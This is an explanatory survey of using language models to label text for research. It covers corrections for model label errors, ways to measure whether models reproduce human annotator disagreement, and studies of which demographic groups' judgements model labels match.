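Researchers can try to get more out of each human label by choosing which items people see. In confidence-driven inference, a method by Gligorić and colleagues that Baumann and colleagues tested, the model gives a confidence score with each label. A separate program learns from these scores where the model tends to be wrong, and items with likely errors have a higher chance of going to people. The formula above keeps the estimate unbiased by counting an item with a 50% chance of selection twice and one with a 5% chance twenty times. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, how the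 items were chosen made little difference. One reason may be that stated confidence is a poor guide to human judgement. Reiter and colleagues found that it matched how often a model would repeat its own label much better than how often a person would agree. Stated confidence also fell by almost 7 points for offensive language when the same tweets came in batches of six. Poor confidence scores waste some of the human labels, but they don't bias the corrected estimate.

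A team can also keep the model's probabilities instead of only its most likely label. A model might put the probability of hate speech at 45% for one comment and 5% for another. If the team keeps only the most likely label, both become "not hate speech". Wang and Li had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give probabilities for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then compared regressions that used the probabilities with regressions that used only the most likely label.

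Without correction, probabilities gave a smaller error than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. After correction, they did so in all nine, reducing the error by 3% to 21% with the simpler method and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. On the comments and the protest reports, the simpler correction with single labels was less accurate than the human sample alone for all three models. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities was more accurate than the human sample in all nine cases. Adding a model to a few hundred human labels can therefore improve accuracy, but a crude correction can lose that benefit.

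### Bounds for texts without a single right label

These corrections treat the human label as the right answer for each item. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people tend to disagree over the same texts. For texts where the rules permit more than one answer, they propose calculating the lowest and highest results that the possible labels allow, instead of forcing a label on each text.

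Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts, of which 250 are clearly positive, 600 are clearly negative and 150 are ambiguous. If every ambiguous text counts as negative, the positive share is 250/1,000, or 25%. If they all count as positive, it is 400/1,000, or 40%. Researchers would report that the share lies between 25% and 40%.

Judging every text for ambiguity would be expensive, so people judge a random subset, and disagreement among several models is used to estimate ambiguity in the rest. The researchers then correct that estimate with the same formula as before, using people's judgements of ambiguity in place of their labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible, because wrongly including a clear text only makes the range wider, while overlooking an ambiguous one can make it too narrow.

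The bounds accurately reflect what the codebook leaves open, but they don't show how people divide. If 30% of readers would call each of the 150 ambiguous texts positive, the average reader's answer is 29.5%, which can't be worked out from a range of 25% to 40%. If people disagree about every text, the bounds run from 0% to 100% and are useless, as Nakamura and colleagues accept. People's answers could still give a definite result in that case, such as 30% of them objecting to each of 1,000 comments.

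### Correcting towards the majority or towards the share

Correction moves an estimate towards whatever the human sample measures. In two of Wang and Li's three datasets, all or most of the texts had each been labelled by several people. On those texts, the models' probabilities were closer to the spread of people's labels than single labels were. But the target of the regressions was still the most common human label, so the extra information about disagreement only helped to predict that label.

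In the example with 10,000 comments, the 26% could also come from majority votes. Suppose five people labelled each of the 500 sampled comments and split as follows.

| Votes for "offensive" | Comments | Majority label | "Offensive" votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 130 | Offensive | 520 |
| 1 of 5 | 280 | Not offensive | 280 |
| 0 of 5 | 90 | Not offensive | 0 |
| All | 500 | 26% offensive | 800 of 2,500 (32%) |

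If Yᵢ is the majority label, the corrected estimate is again 25%. This is a good measure of the share of comments that a majority would vote against. The 280 people who objected on their own do not affect it, and collecting more human labels of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

If Yᵢ is instead the share of the five people who chose "offensive", the human figure for the sample is 32%, and the corrected estimate is 20% + (32% − 21%) = 31%. The formula and the votes are the same, but the researchers no longer reduce each comment's votes to one label before comparing people with the model. The estimate is now the average share of people who would call a comment offensive, and every dissenting vote counts towards it.

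Estimating this target need not require more labels, because single labels from randomly chosen people also average out to the share who object. With 2,500 votes, a team could collect one vote on each of 2,500 comments instead of five on each of 500. The average would usually be more precise, but the team would not learn which comments divide people. The people labeling also have to be a random sample of the population being estimated. A correction based on students' labels gives the share of students who would object. A separate estimate for a minority group needs enough members of that group in the sample.

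The correction doesn't change the labels on individual comments, whichever target the team chooses. The 40 and 15 mismatches in the sample suggest that the model missed about 800 offensive comments in the full collection and wrongly flagged about 300. The correction adds the net difference of 500 to the total, but it doesn't identify the mislabeled comments outside the sample. The corrected values can't serve as labels either, because they make sense only as part of an average. A sampled comment that people called offensive and the model did not gets a value of 20, and the reverse mismatch gets −19.

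The average share of people who find a comment offensive is useful to a researcher who wants to know how much offensive language a forum contains, but not to a moderator who has to decide on one comment or a developer who needs a label for each training example. An average of 31% could mean that nearly a third of the comments offend everyone, or that every comment offends nearly a third of people. To tell these situations apart for comments outside the sample, the team needs either several people's votes on those comments or a model that can predict how people would split.

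## Whether models reproduce the spread of human labels

Current models are weak at predicting how annotators would split on a particular comment. They are usually somewhat less certain about items that people disagree on, but the share of annotators they predict for each label is often far from the actual share. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask for the prediction and on whether the model has learned from individual annotators' labels.

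### Measuring a predicted split

For yes-or-no labels, researchers compare p, the share of people who answered "yes" to an item, with p̂, the share that the model predicts.

Variance correlation measures whether the model predicts disagreement on the items where people disagree. The variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 at an even split. Researchers calculate the variance for the people and for the model on every item, then correlate the two sets of values, so the best score is 1.

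Distributional alignment is the average difference between the shares, |p − p̂|, over all items, so a lower score is better despite the name.

In this invented example, three models predict what share of people would call each of four comments offensive.

| | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C | Comment D | Variance correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | | |
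| Cautious model | 25% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 | 20 points |
| Muted model | 0% | 2% | 10% | 12% | 0.98 | 19 points |
| Reversed model | 100% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 1.00 | 50 points |

The cautious model gives nearly the same answer for every comment. Its answers are never far off, but they don't help identify the contested comments. The muted model has almost the same average gap and identifies contested comments very well, but it predicts that 12% of people would object to a comment that half of them object to. The reversed model predicts exactly the right amount of disagreement on every comment but gets the direction wrong on three of the four.

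When there are more than two labels, such as a list of emotions, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i, qᵢ is the share the model assigns to that label, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. If people split 60 to 40 and the model always gives the majority label, m is 80 to 20 and the divergence is about 0.24. If the model predicts an even split, the divergence is less than 0.01.

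Even a perfect prediction of what people in general would say rarely has a divergence of 0, because the votes of a few annotators only roughly reflect the wider population. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, a model that predicts exactly 60% will still have an average divergence of about 0.09 from the votes of three annotators.

A model's confidence in its own label can be calibrated without matching the share of annotators who chose that label. A model is calibrated if its labels match the gold label as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence match. Suppose 60% of annotators call each of 100 comments offensive, and the gold label is "offensive" every time. A model that gives this label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 100% is a poor forecast of how people vote because 40% of annotators disagree.

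In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to explain how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Earlier research had found that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than other models, but Ni and colleagues found them worse at predicting strong disagreement among people. Developers train these models to write long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

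### Asking for a share or sampling answers

Researchers can ask a model for a distribution of labels, for example with the question "What percentage of annotators would call this post hate speech?" The answer is a verbalised distribution. They can also ask the model to label the post many times and count the labels, which gives a sampled distribution.

Early tests either sampled answers from a model or used the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) tried both methods on pairs of sentences and found that models failed to capture human disagreement, especially on the pairs people disagreed about most. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) instead asked GPT directly for the distribution of human opinion on four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language.

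Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 pairs of tests, using the same model and items within each pair. Verbalised distributions had the higher variance correlation in 95% of the pairs. They also had the smaller gap in 92.5% of the pairs on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on contested ones. But they predicted the majority label better in only 28.3% of the pairs. A team that chooses a method by its accuracy against gold labels would therefore usually choose the one that is worse at predicting disagreement.

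The comparison is less fair to sampling than these figures suggest. To sample distributions, Ni and colleagues asked the model ten times which label most annotators would give. If 60% of annotators would say "hate speech", the correct answer to that question is "hate speech" all ten times. The uniform answers are therefore partly a correct response to the question, which also helps to explain why sampling did better on majority labels.

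*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), provides cleaner evidence. They told GPT-4o to pick option A with 70% probability and option B with 30%. It picked A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because for some of the distributions they tried, a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

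The same model could state the 70–30 distribution correctly, but this was easy because the prompt included the percentages. Jang and colleagues ran a more informative test with 100 questions from US opinion surveys. They first simulated 100 respondents per question, each with an age, sex, race, education, income and party, and combined their answers. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When the researchers instead asked the model once for the distribution, the figure was 22%. In a separate check, they put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical.

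Much of models' failure to reproduce the spread of human labels seems to come from post-training. OLMo 2, whose developers published its intermediate versions, missed its target distributions by an average of 0.24 before post-training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of the increase came before reinforcement learning, so sampling labels from a model is a poor way to measure disagreement among annotators, even when the model is an ordinary chatbot rather than a reasoning model.

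When a project needs a separate answer for each simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the question and the order of the options between calls, which reduced the error by 21%.

Other recent work mostly supports asking for the distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests on predicting human behaviour, most general-purpose models did better with verbalised distributions. The main exceptions were models built to simulate behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with simulated answers and last with verbalised distributions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that simulated individuals answered too uniformly. They did better only where nearly everyone agreed, because identical answers were then almost right.

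A single model can also produce very different distributions depending on the method used to elicit them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the distribution of travel destinations a model picked one at a time with the distribution it generated when prompted for one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was more than 0.6.

### Reasoning models on contested items

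The main experiment by Ni and colleagues covers five datasets from three sources. One consists of posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. Three come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, with labels for whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The last is HelpSteer2, where people chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Every item had labels from at least four people.

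Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At each of five sizes, they compared a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series with an ordinary model built on the same base. The ordinary model either answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning step by step. They ran each of these three options with and without five worked examples, and with verbalised and sampled distributions, for a total of 60 set-ups. Every prompt included the original annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

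For each dataset, Ni and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 random items and on 200 contested ones, where at least two people had dissented and the minority share was between a third and a half. On the contested items, reasoning models had a smaller gap than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On the random items, they had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons but the higher variance correlation in only 40%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the ordinary models' gap in 70% of comparisons on contested items and 72% on random ones. Ni and colleagues also extended the reasoning models' chains of thought by replacing the marker that ends them with the word "Wait", but this rarely made a significant difference.

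The table shows the average gap on contested items, in percentage points, for verbalised distributions without worked examples.

| | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 23 | 29 | 28 | 22 | 27 |
| Ordinary model, step by step | 21 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| Reasoning model | 22 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

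Reasoning models look less bad in these averages than in the 18% figure. On all five datasets they did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but on four they did better than ordinary models that answered at once. With worked examples, they had the largest gap of the three on four datasets. The safest conclusion is that a team using an ordinary model with a step-by-step prompt would gain nothing on contested items by switching to one of these reasoning models.

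In every row of the table, the average model did worse than someone who knew only that the items were contested and answered 50% each time. The minority share on these items was always at least a third, so that answer would never be more than 17 points off.

To explain the result, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed that all annotators would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, when posts mocked "the left", R1 did not count the left as a protected group, whereas V3 reasoned that people on the left might take offence. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages R1's approach. Amin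 and colleagues saw a similar shift in other reasoning models, from considering the group's views to applying the rule.

Forty posts are limited evidence for this explanation, especially as the researchers chose them because the two models disagreed. The posts also suggest that V3 did better partly because it tended to predict more disagreement. It did so in 87.5% of the cases, which is bound to help when every test item is contested. Some of that predicted disagreement came from superficial features such as capital letters and exclamation marks. No annotator called the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but V3 predicted that 60% would, and R1 predicted 30%. The DeepSeek-R1 models date from early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

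Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of the set-ups compared, but on contested items they narrowed the gap between model and human labels in only 57%. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that larger models were more confident and diverged further from human labels. All the models it covers were still less certain about messages that people disagreed on.

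### Twenty-eight emotions

A yes-or-no task hides much of the variety in human answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept all 28 GoEmotions categories, including "neutral". They also used EmoBank, in which people rate sentences from 1 to 5 for how pleasant, excited and dominant they are. Each of four models labelled 2,000 texts from each dataset 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures, giving 640,000 responses in total.

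They compared these sampled distributions with people's labels, and did the same for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model already fine-tuned on GoEmotions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The right-hand column below is like variance correlation but uses entropy, which also works with many labels.

| GoEmotions | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Entropy correlation |
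|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The four prompted models were only slightly less certain about the comments that people disagreed on. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's distribution closer to the human one, as expected when answers become more varied. But GPT-5.4 mini's entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21, so the extra variety was not concentrated in the comments that divided people. The correlation rose to about 0.2 for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

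Qwen3-8B has the best divergence of the four for much the same reason as the cautious model in the earlier example. It chose "neutral" 16 percentage points too often and avoided large errors. On EmoBank it also had the smallest average error because its ratings stayed near the middle. Their standard deviation was 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's ratings. GPT-5.4 mini made larger errors but followed the rise and fall of people's ratings more closely.

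The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. For gratitude, the correlation between model and human rates ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 across models. For approval, which a reader usually has to infer, it was 0.10 to 0.15. Three of the four models also overestimated the rate of disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points.

These distributions are a flawed measure of disagreement because the prompt told the models to select every emotion that applied. One annotator who marks both joy and surprise produces the same 50–50 distribution as two annotators who each mark one of them. Some of the entropy therefore comes from texts that express several emotions, even though readers may agree on what those emotions are. The experiment also used only sampled distributions. Evidence from Jang and colleagues suggests the models might have done better if asked directly for the share of each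 label.

A researcher who needs only overall patterns may be able to use a model that predicts the labels of individual texts poorly. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement*, by Inoshita and Ueno (2026), examines how often one emotion follows another in conversations. The pattern from GPT-5.4 mini's labels correlated at 0.979 with the pattern from people's majority labels for the same conversations.

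### Variation within one model and between models

Nakamura and colleagues found that different models tend to split on the texts that people split on. This may seem to conflict with the weak correlations above, but it concerns a different quantity. If model j answers "yes" in a share pⱼ of its runs, and p̄ is the average over all models, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ

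The term on the left is the total variance of the answers. The first term on the right is the variation within each model, and the second is the variation between models.

Suppose four models each label a comment many times. If three always answer "offensive" and one never does, 75% of the answers are "offensive" and the total variance is 0.1875, all of it between models. If each model instead answers "offensive" in 75% of its runs, the total variance is the same, but all of it is within models. Sampling a single model repeatedly would show none of the variance in the first case and all of it in the second. Inoshita and colleagues' sampled distributions measure variation within a model, while Nakamura and colleagues' result concerns variation between models, which can be large even when each model always gives the same answer.

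Knowing that models disagree about a text is not enough to know how people divide over it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, by Li, Yu and Li (2026), measures the difference with a panel that includes models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each of the 32 models gave one label per item on three language tasks for which 100 people had labelled every item. Li and colleagues compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did and, as Bang and colleagues did for surveys, expressed the error as an equivalent number of human labels per item. They repeated this with another panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human votes on whether it was toxic.

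The errors they report also make it possible to compare the panels with a blind guess that gives every label an equal share.

| Human labels per item with the same error | 32 models | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of an event | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Toxic comments | 1.5 | 2.4 |

On two tasks, the panel's split was quite informative about how people had answered. It barely beat the blind guess on the first set of sentence pairs, and it did worse than the blind guess on toxicity. The toxicity sample covered the whole range from comments that nobody found toxic to comments that nearly everybody did, so contested comments were more common in it than on a typical site, which favours the blind guess. Even so, for each comment, two randomly chosen people would have given a better estimate of the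 share of people who found it toxic than the 32 models did.

Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human labels on the three language tasks, because the models share errors. Choosing different models helped more than adding similar ones. They took the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked 15th or lower. With the right replacements, the panel's majority label became slightly more accurate, and the split of its votes was worth 11% to 33% more human labels. They selected and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

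Newer models also tend to express uncertainty on harder questions when the answer options allow it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. The options included "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chose this option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they all agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

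This is encouraging, but part of the pattern follows from the design. With only three options, if annotators give three different answers, one of them must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say", so a model that does the same is matching that person's label. The option also doesn't show how opinion divides, because "Hard to say" is the same answer whether people would split evenly or 80 to 20.

### Learning from people's individual labels

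Fine-tuning on the spread of human labels often works better than prompting a much larger model. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of people who had answered "yes". They trained the models on 2,000 posts from Gab, 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and 1,250 pairs of chatbot answers. The table gives the variance correlation on random items.

| | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Best of 30 prompted set-ups |
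|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The fine-tuned model did better on four datasets, even though the right-hand column shows the best set-up for each. On chatbot answers, it learned almost nothing about where people disagree. ModernBERT did no better there, with a correlation of 0.003, yet its average gap on the contested pairs was only 9 points, far smaller than that of any prompted model. One would expect such a small gap from a model that predicts something near 50% for almost every pair. A team that compared models only by this gap would therefore have picked one whose predictions don't show which pairs are contested.

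Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt is much cheaper than fine-tuning but less reliable. Ni and colleagues used five examples, which usually improved predictions on hate speech but made them worse in every comparison on chatbot answers.

Fine-tuning improves predictions when annotators agree, as well as when they disagree. In the emotion study, much of the fine-tuned RoBERTa's lead over the prompted models came from comments where all annotators agreed. On those comments, its divergence from the human labels was 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the prompted models.

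A team can also adjust the model's output without changing the model. Inoshita and colleagues tried three such methods on GoEmotions. The most successful, isotonic regression, learns from human-labelled texts how to convert the model's rate for each emotion into a human rate. A higher model rate can never lead to a lower human one. If a model finds disapproval in 60% of its runs on texts where only 25% of people do, the method replaces 60% with 25%. This reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it for Qwen3-8B. No adjusted model had a divergence below 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the fine-tuned model. The method can correct for overuse of a label, but it can't distinguish between two comments to which the model gave the same rate.

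The most direct competition on this problem is the Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which teams receive the same data and predict labels they haven't seen. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had 15 teams and four datasets. Three of the datasets cover sarcasm, irony in nine languages, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The fourth contains the sentence pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both.

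Language models took the first two places overall in LeWiDi-2025. Both teams gave the model examples of how a particular annotator had labelled earlier items, had it predict that person's next label, and then combined the individual predictions into a distribution. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*), used ten examples per annotator. The winners, Sorensen and Choi, also fine-tuned their model on each dataset. They found that an annotator's past labels improved the predictions a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference. A team with a small fine-tuned model came third and did best on the two smallest datasets, which had 500 items and the same four annotators throughout.

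The winners' improvement over a simple baseline varied by task. People rated sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the organisers measured how many steps along that scale the predicted labels would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution. The winning system's predictions were off by 0.75 steps, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. On irony, the winners got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always predicted the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

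All the annotators in the test data had also labelled items in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new people. The best methods also need each annotator's past labels, which a project that uses only a model does not have.

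## Whose labels are lost: minority readings and minority groups

A project that uses one model's labels loses some people's readings of contested items. Those people may have little in common, or most of them may belong to one demographic group. If most belong to one group, its members would often find the resulting system wrong about comments. Most of the evidence comes from American annotators. On some tasks, models' labels match those of white annotators slightly better than those of Black annotators, but people within each group also disagree a great deal. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group does not reliably remove this difference.

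### One loss, three patterns

Suppose ten people label 100 comments, and three of the ten belong to a minority group. They split 7 to 3 on every comment, and a model always gives the majority label. The model's labels then differ from 300 of the 1,000 human labels, no matter which annotators gave those 300.

| Who dissents | Model's agreement with the minority group | Model's agreement with the others |
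|---|---|---|
| Different people on each comment, all equally often | 70% | 70% |
| The same three people, one of them from the minority group | 67% | 71% |
| The three members of the minority group | 0% | 100% |

If the dissenters change from comment to comment, everyone loses the same number of labels and no group is worse off. If the same three people always dissent but only one of them is from the minority group, the group averages look almost equal, even though the model never agrees with those three. They might share something nobody recorded, such as experience of online harassment. Losing minority readings means losing a minority group only in the last row. The comments are equally contested in all three cases, so a measure of disagreement such as entropy is the same in all three.

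Real models don't always match the majority either. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 annotators in DICES-350. GPT-4 rated 27 of the 350 conversations safe although most annotators had called them unsafe. In 17 of these, a user asked for medical, legal or similar advice and the chatbot gave a harmless-looking answer. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators had accepted, usually because the chatbot repeated a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark.

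In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) found signs that models' labels can even be closer to those of dissenters than to those of annotators who usually agree with the majority. They studied eleven annotators who had labelled emotions or moral themes in Reddit comments. To find each model's defaults, they gave it worked examples with shuffled labels, which carried no information about any annotator's judgement. In 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the annotators who agreed most with the majority tended to be further from the model's default, while the opposite held in four.

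They then gave the models 45 examples with one annotator's real labels. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the models did better, or improved more, on annotators who were further from the majority. Only six of those 17 results were statistically significant, and each is based on five or six people and at most 100 test comments. Some dissenters may also be easy to imitate. One annotator chose the label "authority" unusually often, even for comments that merely mentioned an authority figure, and most models got better at predicting that label from the examples. The researchers did not compare demographic groups, so the dissenters are known to be a minority only in how they label.

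### Which groups models agree with

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, looked for group differences in four datasets. Two come from POPQUORN, in which a roughly representative sample of Americans rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness on a five-point scale. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled every text with three prompts. Brown and colleagues compared each model label with each individual annotator's label and used regressions to find what predicted a match.

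The table shows which annotators the models agreed with more often.

| | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media posts | Non-white | Not men | No degree |
| Offensive comments (POPQUORN) | White | Not men (one model only) | No degree |
| Polite emails (POPQUORN) | White | Not men | Degree |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

The differences were small, and some of those for the emails were not statistically significant. On a scale where 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups, the estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. Within a dataset, different models generally agreed more with the same group, but that group changed between datasets. Brown and colleagues therefore suspect that the differences come from the task or the annotator pool, and they conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern".

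Disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than demographics did. This is partly arithmetic, because if people split 60 to 40, a single label can match at most 60% of them, whoever the other 40% are. The finding is consistent with all three rows of the earlier example, so it is weak evidence that no group loses out.

Brown and colleagues also put all non-white annotators into one category, so a gap that affects only Black annotators would shrink in the average. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, kept Black and Asian annotators separate and compared the ratings of nine models, including GPT-4, with each group's average ratings in POPQUORN. For both offensiveness and politeness, the models' ratings were closer to the white average than to the Black or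 Asian average.

Noise probably explains part of that gap, as it may for the narrower groups in DICES. Each comment in the offensiveness data has about nine ratings, six or seven from white annotators and about two from everyone else, so the Black and Asian averages are much less reliable. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model with one person at a time. They still found slightly more agreement with white annotators in POPQUORN, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

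Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared full distributions of ratings. They used 23 open-weight models on POPQUORN and on a third task, rating how intimate tweets are. From the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible answers, they calculated its similarity to each group's ratings:

s = 1 − ¼ Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

For k from 1 to 4, Pₖ is the share of the model's probability at or below step k of the scale, and Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings at or below that step. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

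All the post-trained models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. On average, similarity was 0.047 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about 19% of the answers by one step. The models were also closest to annotators with a college degree, while their similarity to men and women differed by less than 0.01. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of annotators per group, the gaps shrank but the order stayed the same for post-trained models. These results are the best evidence of a modest racial gap, but they don't independently confirm the two earlier results because all three studies rely heavily on the same POPQUORN ratings.

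On chatbot safety, Movva and colleagues could not tell whether such a gap exists. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of annotators who called a conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator and 0.72 for the average of three random annotators. The researchers then compared GPT-4's ratings with those of ten groups defined by race and gender, and shuffled the annotators' demographic labels 5,000 times to see what correlations chance alone would produce. Every group's correlation fell within the range from the shuffled data, but the ranges were wide, running from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women.

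In the same data, annotators also varied considerably within groups. The standard deviation of individual annotators' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool, and within the ten groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. Race and gender were therefore often weak predictors of how closely GPT-4 matched an annotator's judgement.

### Annotators outside the United States

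*The Ghost Annotator* includes a dataset of 4,554 comments with offensiveness ratings from many world regions, about 32 per comment. A "ghost" is a label from the model that none of a comment's annotators chose. The method scores how unusual each label is, given the model's probabilities. Three quartiles of each annotator's scores form that annotator's profile, and three quartiles of the ghost labels' scores form the model's.

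The researchers ranked the annotators by how similar their profiles were to the model's and calculated the share of each group in the closest quarter. If group membership made no difference, the expected share would be 25%. They repeated this with model profiles from three other datasets on hate speech, violence and unacceptable comments. The table shows the groups least and most similar to the models using these profiles.

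| Source of the model's profile | Men aged 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa | Women aged 30–50, Oceania |
|---|---|---|
| The other three datasets, all four models | 21–22% | 28–29% |
| Same dataset, Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 33% |
| Same dataset, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24% | 29% |
| Same dataset, Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 29% |
| Same dataset, Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 35% |

The researchers regard the first row as evidence of a shared bias, probably from the text used to train the models. The numbers are too small to firmly support that conclusion. There were 169 young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, so 21.5% means about 36 in the closest quarter, compared with an expected 42. A difference of six people could easily be chance, especially in the lowest of ten groups. The near-identical results for four models add little evidence, because all four were compared with the same annotators. With profiles from the same dataset,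 the shortfall for Llama 3.2 1B is too large to attribute to chance, but Llama 3.1 8B shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. All four models are also small by current standards.

Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the annotator pool. Recruiting more annotators from a group lets researchers better measure how far a model's labels are from that group's, but it doesn't change the model's labels unless someone uses the new data to train or correct it.

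In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar tested 17 models on hate speech using 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. One reads, "Let Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB." They told the model in the prompt that it was an annotator with one of 21 identities, such as female, Hindu or journalist. They then switched the identity, for example to "not female", and counted how often the label changed.

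The label changed in 0.86% of cases when Qwen 2.5 7B switched between "female" and "not female", but in 31.45% when GPT-3.5 Turbo switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". Larger models were not consistently more stable. Many also labelled the comments poorly. GPT-4o mini, for instance, had an F1 score of 42.4 out of 100 when it answered as a politician.

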